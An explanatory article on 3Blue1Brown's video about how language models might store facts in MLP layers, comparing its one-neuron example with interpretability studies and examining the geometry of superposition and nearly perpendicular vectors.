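# 3Blue1Brown's "How might LLMs store facts" and its explanation of superposition

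## What the video is and what it assumes

"How might LLMs store facts" is a video by Grant Sanderson about large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He released it on 31 August 2024 as chapter 7 of the deep learning series on 3Blue1Brown, his YouTube channel about math. The course catalogue Class Central lists its length as 23 minutes. The video explains one component of a language model, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), and how it could store a fact about the world. The official written version, *How might LLMs store facts* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), follows the video closely and corrects an error in one of the video's demonstrations.

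If an LLM is given the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and predicts "basketball", its hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, must somewhere encode an association between this person and this sport. Sanderson asks where that association is and how it works. Most of the video works through an example of an MLP that stores this single fact in a form simple enough to check by hand. Near the end, he explains that facts in a real model are probably much harder to find because of superposition, the representation of more features than a network has dimensions.

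### The series and the missing chapter on training

3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks*, the official list of lessons, dates the first chapters of the series to October and November 2017, before the current interest in language models. They start with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. In April 2024 Sanderson added a chapter on transformers, the network design that underlies LLMs, and six days later one on attention, the part of a transformer that relates words to their context. Chapter 7 covers the other large part of a transformer, and Sanderson mostly assumes that viewers have seen the previous two chapters.

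In *Attention in transformers, step-by-step*, Sanderson and Sun (2024) promised "a lot more about the training process" in chapter 7, but in that chapter Sanderson postponed the subject again. He said a later chapter would cover the cost function that scores a language model's predictions, fine-tuning with human feedback, and scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training data. He also warned that other videos would come first and that "it might be a while".

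The next lesson after chapter 7 came out nearly two years later. It is *But what is Cross-Entropy?*, published on 16 July 2026 and now linked from the chapter's official page. Cross-entropy is the usual cost function for language models. It penalizes a model according to how little probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. In his June 2026 newsletter post *Reinventing Entropy*, Sanderson wrote that he had planned a video on cross-entropy in April, and that the plan had since grown into a three-part series on the phrase "compression is intelligence". The cross-entropy lesson is the second part of that series, which is about information theory. According to 3Blue1Brown's announcement, the lesson starts from data compression and then covers a few applications to machine learning. The site follows it with a guest video by Welch Labs about AI images and videos, rather than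 a chapter on human feedback or scaling laws.

### What Sanderson drew on

The Michael Jordan example comes from *Fact Finding*, a series of posts that Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues began on 23 December 2023 about how a real language model recalls which sport an athlete plays. They work at Google DeepMind in mechanistic interpretability, a field that uses a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to explain what it computes. Sanderson credits them with "partial results", chiefly the conclusion that facts seem to be stored in the MLPs, and tells viewers that a full understanding of the mechanism is still missing. He also says that a conversation with Neel Nanda inspired the lesson's layout.

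For the part on superposition, Sanderson refers viewers to posts by the AI company Anthropic on sparse autoencoders, networks that researchers train to break a model's internal activity into separate features. That part relies on a mathematical fact about how many nearly perpendicular directions fit into a space with many dimensions. The fact is not a standard piece of geometric intuition. Sanderson explains mathematics for a living, and he says in *How might LLMs store facts* that he "actually didn't know" it until he studied transformers.

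### Tokens, attention and MLPs

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024) gives the example "To date, the cleverest thinker of all time was". Most of its words are one token each, the comma is its own token, and "cleverest" is split into "cle", "ve" and "rest".

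The model stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary. A vector is a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow or a point in space. GPT-3, the OpenAI model whose figures Sanderson uses throughout, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and vectors of 12,288 numbers, so the space containing these vectors, called the embedding space, has 12,288 dimensions. At the start, a vector reflects only the token and its position in the text. The model looks up the same entry for "mole" whether the word means an animal or a spot on the skin.

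The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3, and each layer contains an attention block and an MLP.

Attention moves information between tokens. The vector for "tower" begins as something generic about tall structures. If "Eiffel" comes before it, an attention block can add information from that token, so that the vector at "tower" points towards Paris and things made of iron. If "miniature" comes before both, the vector can also turn away from large things. In GPT-style models, information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, because the model is trained to predict the next token at every position of a passage at once, and information from later tokens would give the answers away. In the Michael Jordan example, the vector at "Jordan" can therefore take in information from "Michael", but not the reverse, so a single vector can represent the full name only at the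 second token or later.

An MLP applies the same calculation to each vector separately, without moving information between tokens. Sanderson and Sun compare this step to asking a long list of questions about each vector and updating the vector according to the answers. When the MLP processes the vector at "Jordan", it has no access to the preceding vector, at "Michael", so it can use the first name only if attention has already added that information to the "Jordan" vector.

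Both kinds of block add their output to what came in. If $\vec{E}$ is the vector that enters a block and $\Delta\vec{E}$ is what the block computes from it (together with the other tokens' vectors, in the case of attention), then the vector that leaves is

$$\vec{E}' = \vec{E} + \Delta\vec{E}.$$

In the phrase "a fluffy blue creature", an attention block can compute a change that carries "fluffy" and "blue" and add it to the vector for "creature", which still represents a creature. Similarly, an MLP can add a fact about basketball to a vector that represents Michael Jordan without having to encode the name again. Sanderson mentions a normalization step between blocks, which rescales the vectors, but leaves it out of his explanation.

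After the last layer, the model predicts the next token by turning only the final token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

### Directions as meanings

None of this would help anyone to find a fact in a model if the 12,288 numbers were an arbitrary code. Sanderson's working idea is that directions in the embedding space have meanings. His standard illustration starts with the vectors for "woman" and "man". Subtracting the second from the first gives an arrow that leads from one to the other, and adding this arrow to the vector for "uncle" leads to a point very close to "aunt":

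$$\vec{v}_{\text{uncle}} + (\vec{v}_{\text{woman}} - \vec{v}_{\text{man}}) \approx \vec{v}_{\text{aunt}}.$$

That arrow emerged from training and wasn't programmed in, apparently because treating gender the same way across many words was useful to the model. In the model Sanderson tried, the better-known example, from "king" to "queen", gave less clean results than words for family relations. He guesses that this is because people don't use "queen" in writing merely as the feminine of "king".

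Sanderson ran these demonstrations on a simple word-vector model, in which every word has one fixed vector. They are good evidence that training can produce meaningful directions, but weaker evidence about the middle of GPT-3, where a token's vector may have absorbed a lot of context, so he presents the extension to GPT-3 as a working hypothesis.

A property of the input that the network represents, such as "the first name is Michael", is a feature. To measure how strongly a vector contains a feature, one takes the dot product of the vector with the feature's direction, that is, one multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results:

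$$\vec{a}\cdot\vec{b} = a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_nb_n.$$

The dot product of two vectors is positive when they point in similar directions, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in opposite directions. For example, the direction (0.6, 0.8) has length one. Its dot product with (3, 4) is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, which is the length of (3, 4), because the two vectors point the same way. Its dot product with (4, −3), which is perpendicular to it, is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0.

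Sanderson and Sun demonstrate the test on real word vectors. They take "cats" minus "cat" as a possible plural direction and compute its dot product with various nouns. Plural nouns consistently score higher than singular ones. The scores for "one", "two", "three" and "four" increase in that order, as if the direction measured how plural a word is.

### The assumptions of the Michael Jordan example

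Sanderson assumes that the embedding space contains a direction for the first name Michael, another for the last name Jordan and a third for basketball, and that these are nearly perpendicular. The first two are written $\vec{M}$ and $\vec{J}$, and each has length one. He also assumes that $\vec{M}\cdot\vec{E}$ is 1 if a vector $\vec{E}$ encodes the first name Michael, and zero or negative otherwise. The same rule applies to the other two directions. A vector for the full name must therefore satisfy both $\vec{M}\cdot\vec{E} = 1$ and $\vec{J}\cdot\vec{E} = 1$.

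The requirement that the directions be nearly perpendicular is easy to pass over, but the example would fail without it. The simplest candidate for a full-name vector is the sum $\vec{M} + \vec{J}$, and testing it for the first name gives

$$\vec{M}\cdot(\vec{M}+\vec{J}) = 1 + \vec{M}\cdot\vec{J}.$$

If the two directions are exactly perpendicular, the last term is zero and the test returns 1, as it should. At 89 degrees it returns about 1.017, which is harmless. At 60 degrees it would return 1.5 and, worse, a vector containing only the last name Jordan would score 0.5 for the first name Michael.

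The exact values of one and zero are a simplification. In Sanderson's own demonstration, plurality came in degrees, and he asks viewers to ignore the "very reasonable question" of what a dot product above one would mean. Normalization would also change a vector's size before it enters the MLP, so the number one has no special status in a real model. The example needs only a clear gap between vectors that contain both names and vectors that contain just one.

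The remaining assumption is that an earlier attention block has already passed the first name to the vector at "Jordan", since "Michael" and "Jordan" are separate tokens and an MLP treats them separately. Of Sanderson's assumptions, this has the most direct experimental support. In their second post, the Google DeepMind researchers traced how Pythia 2.8B, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters, handles athletes' names. They found that its first two layers gather the parts of a name on the name's final token before the MLPs look up the sport. For two-token names, they could replace this stage with the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the last, with a modest loss of accuracy. This sum is very close to Sanderson's $\vec{M} + \vec{J}$.

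Sanderson's example leaves out how basketball gets from the vector at "Jordan" to the vector at the final token, which the model uses to make its prediction. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the final token is "of", so after an MLP adds basketball at "Jordan", a later attention block still has to move it four tokens along. The example covers only the MLP step, where a vector that already holds both names goes in and comes out holding basketball as well. He claims only that an MLP could do this "at least in principle", which leaves open whether training would ever produce one that does it this way.

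## How an MLP could store one fact, and what was found in a real model

### The Michael Jordan neuron

To add basketball to the vector at "Jordan", an MLP first multiplies the vector by a large matrix and adds a list of constants, the bias. It then applies a simple non-linear function to each number in the result, and finally multiplies by a second matrix and adds a second bias:

$$\Delta\vec{E} = W_\downarrow\,\text{ReLU}(W_\uparrow\vec{E} + \vec{b}_\uparrow) + \vec{b}_\downarrow.$$

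ReLU (rectified linear unit) turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Its outputs are the MLP's neurons, and a neuron is active when its value is positive.

Each row of $W_\uparrow$ is as long as $\vec{E}$, so the first multiplication amounts to taking the dot product of $\vec{E}$ with every row. Sanderson and Sun suppose that one row equals $\vec{M}+\vec{J}$ and that its bias is −1. The matching neuron is then

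$$n = \text{ReLU}(\vec{M}\cdot\vec{E} + \vec{J}\cdot\vec{E} - 1).$$

| Name in the vector | $\vec{M}\cdot\vec{E}$ | $\vec{J}\cdot\vec{E}$ | Sum minus 1 | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Phelps | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alexis Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The neuron acts as an AND gate, active only if the first name is Michael and the last name is Jordan. The example also allows some of the zeros in the table to be negative numbers. The sums would then be lower, and ReLU would turn them into zero as well.

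The second matrix, $W_\downarrow$, is easier to understand by its columns, one for each neuron. The multiplication scales each column by its neuron's value and adds up the results. Suppose the column for this neuron is the basketball direction. The MLP then adds that direction once for Michael Jordan and not at all for the other three names. If the three coordinates of a tiny embedding space stood for Michael, Jordan and basketball, the vector for Michael Jordan would go in as (1, 1, 0) and come out as (1, 1, 1), while the vector for Michael Phelps would stay (1, 0, 0). The column could also be a sum of several directions, so that the same neuron adds the Chicago Bulls and the number 23 along with basketball.

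If the directions are only nearly perpendicular, the gate responds slightly to one name alone. When the angle between $\vec{M}$ and $\vec{J}$ is 89 degrees, a vector that contains only $\vec{M}$ gives 1 + 0.017 − 1 = 0.017, so a little of the basketball direction is added to the vector for every Michael. A bias of −1.1 would prevent this and lower the response to Michael Jordan only from about 1.03 to 0.93.

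### Why a linear step would not be enough

Without a bias or ReLU, the row $\vec{M}+\vec{J}$ would give 2 for Michael Jordan and 1 for Michael Phelps, so the MLP would add half as much of the basketball direction for Phelps as for Jordan. Adding a bias of −1 without ReLU would correctly give 0 for Phelps, but it would give −1 for Tim Duncan, who played basketball professionally, so the MLP would subtract the basketball direction from his vector.

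Other weights would not help either. If the vector for a full name is the sum of a first-name vector and a last-name vector, then any linear function $f$, with or without a constant added, satisfies

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan}),$$

because both sides contain the same four names. The Google DeepMind researchers use this identity in their third post. If $f$ measures basketball and is high for both real players, it has to be high for at least one of the two invented ones. Adding a second matrix makes no difference, since two matrix multiplications in a row are equivalent to one. The model needs something non-linear in between. Many language models use a smoother function than ReLU, called GELU, which can still act as an AND gate reasonably well.

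### How much of GPT-3 is in its MLPs

In GPT-3, $W_\uparrow$ has 49,152 rows, four times the number of dimensions of the embedding space. Sanderson and Sun say that there is no deep reason for the factor of four, though clean multiples suit the hardware. Each row has 12,288 entries, and $W_\downarrow$ has the same shape turned on its side, so the count over 96 layers is

$$12{,}288 \times 49{,}152 \times 2 \times 96 \approx 116\text{ billion}.$$

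The MLPs contain about two-thirds of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. One MLP matrix has about 604 million, while the biases of all 96 MLPs total only about 6 million.

By the same figures, the Michael Jordan neuron needs one row and one column, or 24,576 weights, for a single name. GPT-3 has about 4.7 million neurons, and Nanda and colleagues guess that a model of this size knows more facts than it has neurons. One neuron per person would be easy for researchers to read, but it seemed very inefficient to Nanda and colleagues.

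### Tracing the lookup in Pythia

Google DeepMind's *Fact Finding* gave Pythia 2.8B a line stating that Tiger Woods plays golf, followed by an unfinished line of the same form about another athlete. The other athletes all played baseball, basketball or American football, and the example used golf to avoid favouring one of those three. From several thousand athletes listed in Wikidata, the researchers kept 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. This threshold was meant to limit lucky guesses, a real concern with only three possible answers.

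The researchers worked backwards from the answer. The attention heads (the parallel units of an attention block) that pushed most directly towards the right sport mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name, so the sport had to be present there already. The most important head was in layer 16. When the researchers replaced everything from that layer onwards with a simple linear readout of the three sports, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. Applied to earlier layers, the same readout reached about 90% accuracy by layer 6. The researchers then removed the rest of the prompt and all attention from layer 2 onwards, which had a limited effect on accuracy.

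For athletes with two-token names, this left a sum of two name vectors and a stack of five MLPs, numbered 2 to 6 counting from zero. The stack recalled the sport with 86% accuracy on the filtered set. Guessing would give about 33%, and a readout trained on the summed name vectors, before any of the five MLPs, reached about 50%, probably because some names are distinctive enough to indicate the sport. The study therefore supports the video's general statement that MLPs store facts, at least for this kind of fact, but the lookup was spread over five MLPs.

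### Three tests of a single-step lookup

The third post begins its search for a mechanism with the neuron from the video. Google DeepMind explains that the simplest way to combine two names is a single neuron that computes ReLU(is_michael + is_jordan − 1), which "is literally an AND gate". The researchers expected the model to share neurons between athletes, so they tested a more efficient version, which they call single-step detokenization, where each athlete has many neurons and each neuron serves many athletes.

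A shared neuron might have the row Michael + Tim + Jordan + Duncan and a bias of −1. It is active for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, but also for Tim Jordan, and it has to add facts about both real players whenever it is active. The hope was that this noise would cancel, because all the neurons that Michael Jordan activates would add his facts, while the other facts they add would differ from neuron to neuron. Every neuron would still read the names and write the facts directly, so a single MLP could in theory be enough.

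If that were right, MLPs 2 to 6 would not use one another's results. The researchers cut the path between each pair of MLPs by replacing what one passed to the other with an average. Performance dropped significantly, most of all for paths that started at MLP 2. They point out that this is not decisive on its own, because MLP 2 might do something trivial that later MLPs rely on, such as doubling the last-name vector for every athlete. Cutting the path would then lower performance even though no real intermediate result was lost.

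An AND gate for Michael Jordan gives the same result whether the question is about his sport or his team, so the same neurons should also matter for both. To test this, the researchers found nine facts that Pythia knew about Jordan. They replaced each neuron in the five MLPs with its average value, one at a time, and measured how much the probability of each correct answer changed. The effects barely correlated between facts. The only pair with a moderate correlation was the year the NBA drafted him (1984) and the year of an Olympics he played in (1992). This result also counts against the video's suggestion that one column could hold basketball, the Chicago Bulls and the number 23. But the test covered only one athlete, and other neurons may partly compensate when one is replaced.

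The most direct test asked where the AND happens. For any number inside the model, let $A$ mean that the first name is Michael and $B$ that the last name is Jordan. The researchers averaged the number over athletes' names and computed

$$\text{mean}(A, B) - \text{mean}(\text{not }A, B) - \text{mean}(A, \text{not }B) + \text{mean}(\text{not }A, \text{not }B).$$

They call this the non-linear excess. It is zero if the two names simply add up, positive for an AND and negative for an OR. Before ReLU, the values of the neuron in the video for the four cases are 1, 0, 0 and −1, so the excess is 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. After ReLU, they are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the excess is 1 and all of the AND arises inside that neuron.

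In Pythia, the researchers compared the excess before and after GELU in the neurons that write directly to the layer-16 head. A median of about 23% of the AND effect arose in those neurons. Most of the effect was already present before GELU, so earlier MLPs must have computed it. The measurement takes a difference of differences of differences and involved many subjective choices. The researchers say they don't want to rely on it too heavily, though they report that other reasonable choices gave similar results.

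I would put more weight on the three results together than on any one of them, since their weaknesses are different.

 

The findings support the one-neuron gate no more than the shared version, because both predict that there are no intermediate results, that the same neuron is used for every fact about a person, and that the neuron that writes the answer computes the whole AND.

### Hash and lookup

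The researchers' alternative, "hash and lookup", has two stages. Early MLPs turn the sum of two names into a new vector that is nearly perpendicular to the vector for any other full name, even one that shares a first or last name. Later MLPs connect these new vectors to facts. The identity about Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan explains why a model might need the first stage. A neuron that reads the plain sum of names can't be active for both players without also being active for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, but a neuron that reads the new vectors can, because each full name has its own direction.

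Google DeepMind's findings contradict the strong form of this account, in which the early MLPs scramble all names alike and hold no information about athletes. A readout of the sport improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones, even in the earliest layers.

The researchers found some support for a weaker form of hash and lookup. They took the average MLP output for two real athletes, swapped the athletes' last names, and measured how far the average moved. On a scale where 0 means the contributions of the first and last names still add up and 1 means the swapped names are no closer than random ones, most of the MLPs scored 0.6 to 0.7. MLPs with randomly shuffled weights scored 0.2 to 0.4, so training seems to have strengthened the effect. But any non-linear function breaks up sums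 to some extent, and the researchers concede that a partly true version of hash and lookup is very hard to disprove.

The researchers did find one neuron, in layer 5, with a fairly clear role. It is more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, from 0.167 to 0.284 on baseball players. The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal that is already present, but it still separated the players well (83%) after the researchers removed the directions responsible for that. Unlike the neuron in the video, which stands for a person, this one stands for a sport shared by hundreds of athletes. It also responded to "External" in "External Links" on Wikipedia text, so it isn't specific to baseball.

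After six or seven months of full-time work, Nanda and colleagues concluded that they had mostly failed to explain the mechanism. They suspect there may be little to explain. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help a model work out that George Brett played baseball, so it has to memorize each athlete's sport separately, and nothing in training pushes it to arrange these facts in a way people can read. They recommend treating the early MLPs as a lookup table and studying how later layers use its output. Their evidence is limited to 1,500 facts of one kind, fewer than the roughly 10,000 neurons in each of the five MLPs.

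### What the video leaves out

Sanderson presents his neuron only as a possibility, and Sanderson and Sun warn that individual neurons "very rarely represent a single clean feature". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same simplification, explaining factual recall with a Golden Gate Bridge neuron connected to an "in San Francisco" neuron. It adds that features rarely correspond to single neurons in practice.

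The video does not mention that the study it credits tested a single-step lookup and rejected it. Sanderson corrects the simple picture by saying that a feature probably corresponds to a combination of neurons. A viewer could easily conclude that a real MLP does what the example does, only with many neurons in place of one, which is close to the version that failed in Pythia.

More recent work gives more support to the idea that a single neuron can represent a person. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for such neurons in seven models, using 200 well-known people, places and other entities. For each entity, they picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently across prompts such as "The role of Donald Trump". In Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 99% of these neurons were in the first six layers. Reversing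 and amplifying the neuron for Barack Obama cut the model's score for recalling facts about him from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test.

The researchers also tried the reverse, switching on the neuron for an entity whose name was missing from the question. They replaced the name with "X" and put the average vector for an entity at that position. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, its top five predictions included a correct answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on a neuron for some other entity. They chose the strength of the intervention separately for each entity, which probably inflates the result, and the effects were weaker in the other models, especially outside the Qwen family.

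Yona and colleagues describe these neurons as access points to facts located elsewhere in the network. On this reading, Qwen2.5-7B has something like the first half of Sanderson's example, a neuron that recognizes a name, while the facts come from later and more distributed processing. The recognition is also not always specific, since the search picked the same neuron for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another for both Troy and Helen of Troy.

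### Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin

Sanderson's neuron recognizes a name and supplies the fact in one step. In a chatbot, recognizing a name and supplying an answer can happen separately. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". Asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it replied that it could find no record of him. When given a sentence about Batkin to continue, without the chat format, it produced "pickleball".

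To see what made the difference, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLPs using 30 million features, with few active at once. They found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. Features connected with Michael Jordan activate features for known entities and known answers, which suppress it.

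Interventions in Haiku itself mostly agreed with this account. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened them for Jordan, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

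The same features may explain some false answers. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognized his name. When the researchers suppressed these features enough, the model declined to answer.

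## Superposition and the number of nearly perpendicular directions

A space with $d$ dimensions can hold at most $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. If every feature needed its own perpendicular direction, GPT-3's embedding space could hold only 12,288 features. Near the end of the video, Sanderson relaxes this requirement and lets the angle between any two directions be anywhere from 85 to 95 degrees. The number of directions that fit then grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which makes superposition possible.

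Sanderson and Sun apply the same idea to the 49,152 neurons in each of GPT-3's MLPs. They suggest that superposition might explain why language models are hard to interpret and why they improve so much with size.

### The demonstration and its error

To illustrate the claim, Sanderson wrote a Python program that started with 10,000 random vectors in 100 dimensions. The angles between them already clustered around 90 degrees. The program then nudged the vectors repeatedly to make them more perpendicular, and the final plot seemed to show that the angle between every pair was between 89 and 91 degrees.

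That result was wrong. In a correction on the lesson page, Sanderson explains that a few pairs had dot products near 1 or −1, so they were almost parallel or almost opposite, but they weren't visible in the plot. His cost function, the quantity the program tried to minimize, hardly penalized such pairs. He also thinks the result is impossible in 100 dimensions.

It is certainly impossible. The proof is a formula from 1974 called the Welch bound, which Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, apply to language models. The dot product of two unit vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, and for $N$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, with $N$ larger than $d$, the largest cosine (ignoring its sign) satisfies

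$$\max|\cos| \ge \sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d(N-1)}}.$$

For 10,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, the right-hand side is 0.0995, so at least one pair is 5.7 degrees or more away from perpendicular. The formula also implies that at most 103 vectors can have every pair within one degree of perpendicular, only three more than the number that can be exactly perpendicular. A tolerance of five degrees raises the limit to 412.

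The bound comes from the average squared cosine between pairs of vectors, which cannot be less than the expression under the square root, here 0.0099, however the vectors are arranged. Random vectors in 100 dimensions already average 0.01, so the program could barely lower this average and could do little except move error from some pairs to others. If nearly all pairs are within one degree of perpendicular, the remaining pairs must account for almost the entire sum of the squared cosines. No squared cosine exceeds 1, so there must be at least 480,000 of these remaining pairs. That is still under 1% of the 50 million pairs, so they are easy to miss in a plot.

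The simplest way to get such a plot is to bunch the vectors on 100 perpendicular axes, with 100 vectors on each. Every vector is then exactly perpendicular to 9,900 of the other 9,999, so 99% of the pairs look perfect, while the other 1% are parallel. Whether a program prefers this arrangement to a random one depends on how its cost function treats large cosines:

| Average over all pairs | Random vectors | Bunched on 100 axes |
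|---|---|---|
| Cosine, ignoring sign | 0.080 | 0.0099 |
| Cosine squared | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |
| Cosine to the fourth power | 0.0003 | 0.0099 |

A loss function that adds up the plain cosines is much lower when the directions are bunched together than when they are spread out. Squaring the cosines makes the two losses almost equal, and raising them to higher powers gives the bunched arrangement a high loss.

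Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, ran a similar optimization with powers between 40 and 60, which make the program adjust mainly the worst pair. The results closely fit the formula $\max|\cos| \approx \sqrt{1.293\,\ln(N/d)/d}$. The formula gives about 0.24 for Sanderson's numbers, which lie slightly outside the range Guha tested. A corrected demonstration would therefore probably end with angles between about 76 and 104 degrees.

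### Why the general claim is still true

The number of nearly perpendicular vectors grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, $d$, and the proof is short. The blog post *There are exponentially many vectors with small inner product*, from Longest path search, uses a coin flip to set each coordinate to $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$, so every vector has length one. The dot product of two such vectors is a sum of $d$ terms with random signs. Most of the terms cancel, typically leaving a total of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size.

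Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest cosine allowed. The chance that a given pair exceeds it in either direction is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Among $N$ vectors there are fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, so the chance that any of them fails is less than $N^2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. As long as this is no more than 1, at least one set of coin flips produces no bad pair at all. A space with $d$ dimensions therefore has room for at least about

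$$N = e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$$

nearly perpendicular vectors. At 85 degrees $\varepsilon$ is 0.087, and with GPT-3's 12,288 dimensions the formula gives nearly 14 billion. With 100 dimensions it gives 1.2, which is no use at all. The exponential growth only becomes noticeable once $d\varepsilon^2$ is well above 1, and in the demonstration it was 0.03.

Longest path search points out that if no two vectors in $d$ dimensions may be less than 90 degrees apart, at most $2d$ of them fit, namely the axes and their opposites. Allowing angles slightly below 90 degrees makes the limit grow exponentially with $d$.

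After the video came out, a viewer named Nick Yoder sent Sanderson some estimates, which are now on the lesson page. For 85 degrees and 12,288 dimensions, Yoder gives "well over 40 Billion" vectors and probably more than $10^{17}$. For 116,000 dimensions, which he considers plausible for GPT-4 or later models, he gives more than $10^{100}$ and probably more than $10^{160}$. Both of the "probably" figures are correct. One can choose the vectors one at a time, each nearly perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Each vector rules out at most a fraction $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$ of the possible choices, so this process yields at least $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{d\varepsilon^2/2}$ vectors, which is about $10^{20}$ for 12,288 dimensions and $10^{191}$ for 116,000.

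Yoder also says that for the range from 89 to 91 degrees, things don't get interesting until there are more than 250,000 dimensions. This is roughly right for random vectors, whose guaranteed number overtakes the number of dimensions at about 157,000. Carefully designed sets can outnumber the dimensions in much smaller spaces. In 4,096 dimensions, we can start with the 4,096 axes and add 4,096 mutually perpendicular vectors whose coordinates are all $+1/64$ or $-1/64$. The cosine between each new vector and each axis is then also $+1/64$ or $-1/64$, so the angle between them is within one degree of 90. A construction from coding theory gives 2,049 such perpendicular sets in total, or 8.4 million vectors. GPT-3's space has three times as many dimensions and could hold 25 million, so it has room for many more directions than dimensions even with the tolerance in Sanderson's failed demonstration.

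Sanderson describes the exponential growth as a consequence of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. The lemma is that any $N$ points in a space of any dimension can be mapped to a space with about $\ln(N)/\varepsilon^2$ dimensions so that the squared distance between any two of them changes by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$. Applying it to $N$ perpendicular unit vectors and the origin gives $N$ nearly perpendicular vectors in the smaller space. Gupta's lecture notes, *Dimension Reduction and the JL Lemma*, introduce the lemma as extending the fact about nearly perpendicular vectors to arbitrary sets of points.

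The attribution is therefore fair, but the lemma gives poor estimates of how many nearly perpendicular vectors can fit, because it guarantees much more than is needed here. In *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, Luisto (2025) applied it directly to 768 dimensions, allowing cosines of up to about a third. It guaranteed only about 13 vectors, even though the space has room for 768 exactly perpendicular ones.

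### Interference and the need for sparse features

The idea that language models might use this extra room comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Earlier researchers had speculated about superposition, and this group, mostly at Anthropic, set out to demonstrate it in a network small enough to understand completely. In one experiment, a network had to compress five features of different importance into two dimensions and then recover them with the help of a ReLU.

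When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

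The frequency matters because of interference. Suppose that $k$ features are active at once, each with strength 1 and a random direction, and the model tests for some other feature by taking a dot product. Each active feature contributes an error of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with a random sign, so the total error is typically

$$\sqrt{k/d}.$$

In 12,288 dimensions, the typical interference from 100 active features is 0.09, which is small compared with the reading of 1 from a feature that is present. With 10,000 active features it is 0.9, and the reading is nearly useless for telling whether a feature is present. Superposition therefore needs sparse features, with only a few active at any moment. That seems reasonable for language, since a passage about basketball is unrelated to most of the facts a model stores.

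The random signs matter because twelve active features at 85 degrees would be enough to produce a false reading of 1 if their errors all had the same sign. Limiting how far each pair can be from perpendicular does not prevent this, so a model also has to avoid putting features that often occur together in directions whose errors add up.

A non-linear step can remove small errors, as the more negative bias did for the Michael Jordan neuron, but this has limits when the number of features is very large. Suppose a model with 10 billion random directions and 100 active features counts a feature as present whenever its reading is above 0.5. That cutoff is about 5.5 times the typical error, but with 10 billion features to test, roughly 150 absent features would still pass, outnumbering the active ones. The number of directions that fit into a space is therefore an upper limit on how many features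 a model can use.

### Angles measured in real models

Token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up before any processing, are the easiest to measure. In many models, the angles between them are not centred on 90 degrees. Luisto compared all pairs of token vectors in 13 models and found a mean cosine of 0.27 for the smallest GPT-2, which corresponds to 74 degrees. For one version of BERT, an older Google model, the mean was 0.44, or 64 degrees. RoBERTa-base, which has the same design and 768 dimensions as that BERT, had a mean of only 0.02, or 89 degrees.

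Guha measured cosines in dozens of open models and found two groups. In one, the mean cosine was typically between 0.1 and 0.9, and nearly all the models use the same vectors to read tokens in and to predict them at the end. In the other group, which includes most of the models with more dimensions, the cosines were tightly clustered around zero.

These measurements don't refute superposition even for the first group, because a token isn't a feature. "Cat" and "dog" presumably share several features, such as being animals and being nouns, so their vectors should be less than 90 degrees apart even if all the feature directions are perpendicular to each other. Luisto makes a similar point, that most token vectors are probably mixtures of the directions a model uses. For the same reason, nearly perpendicular token vectors are only indirect evidence about the features.

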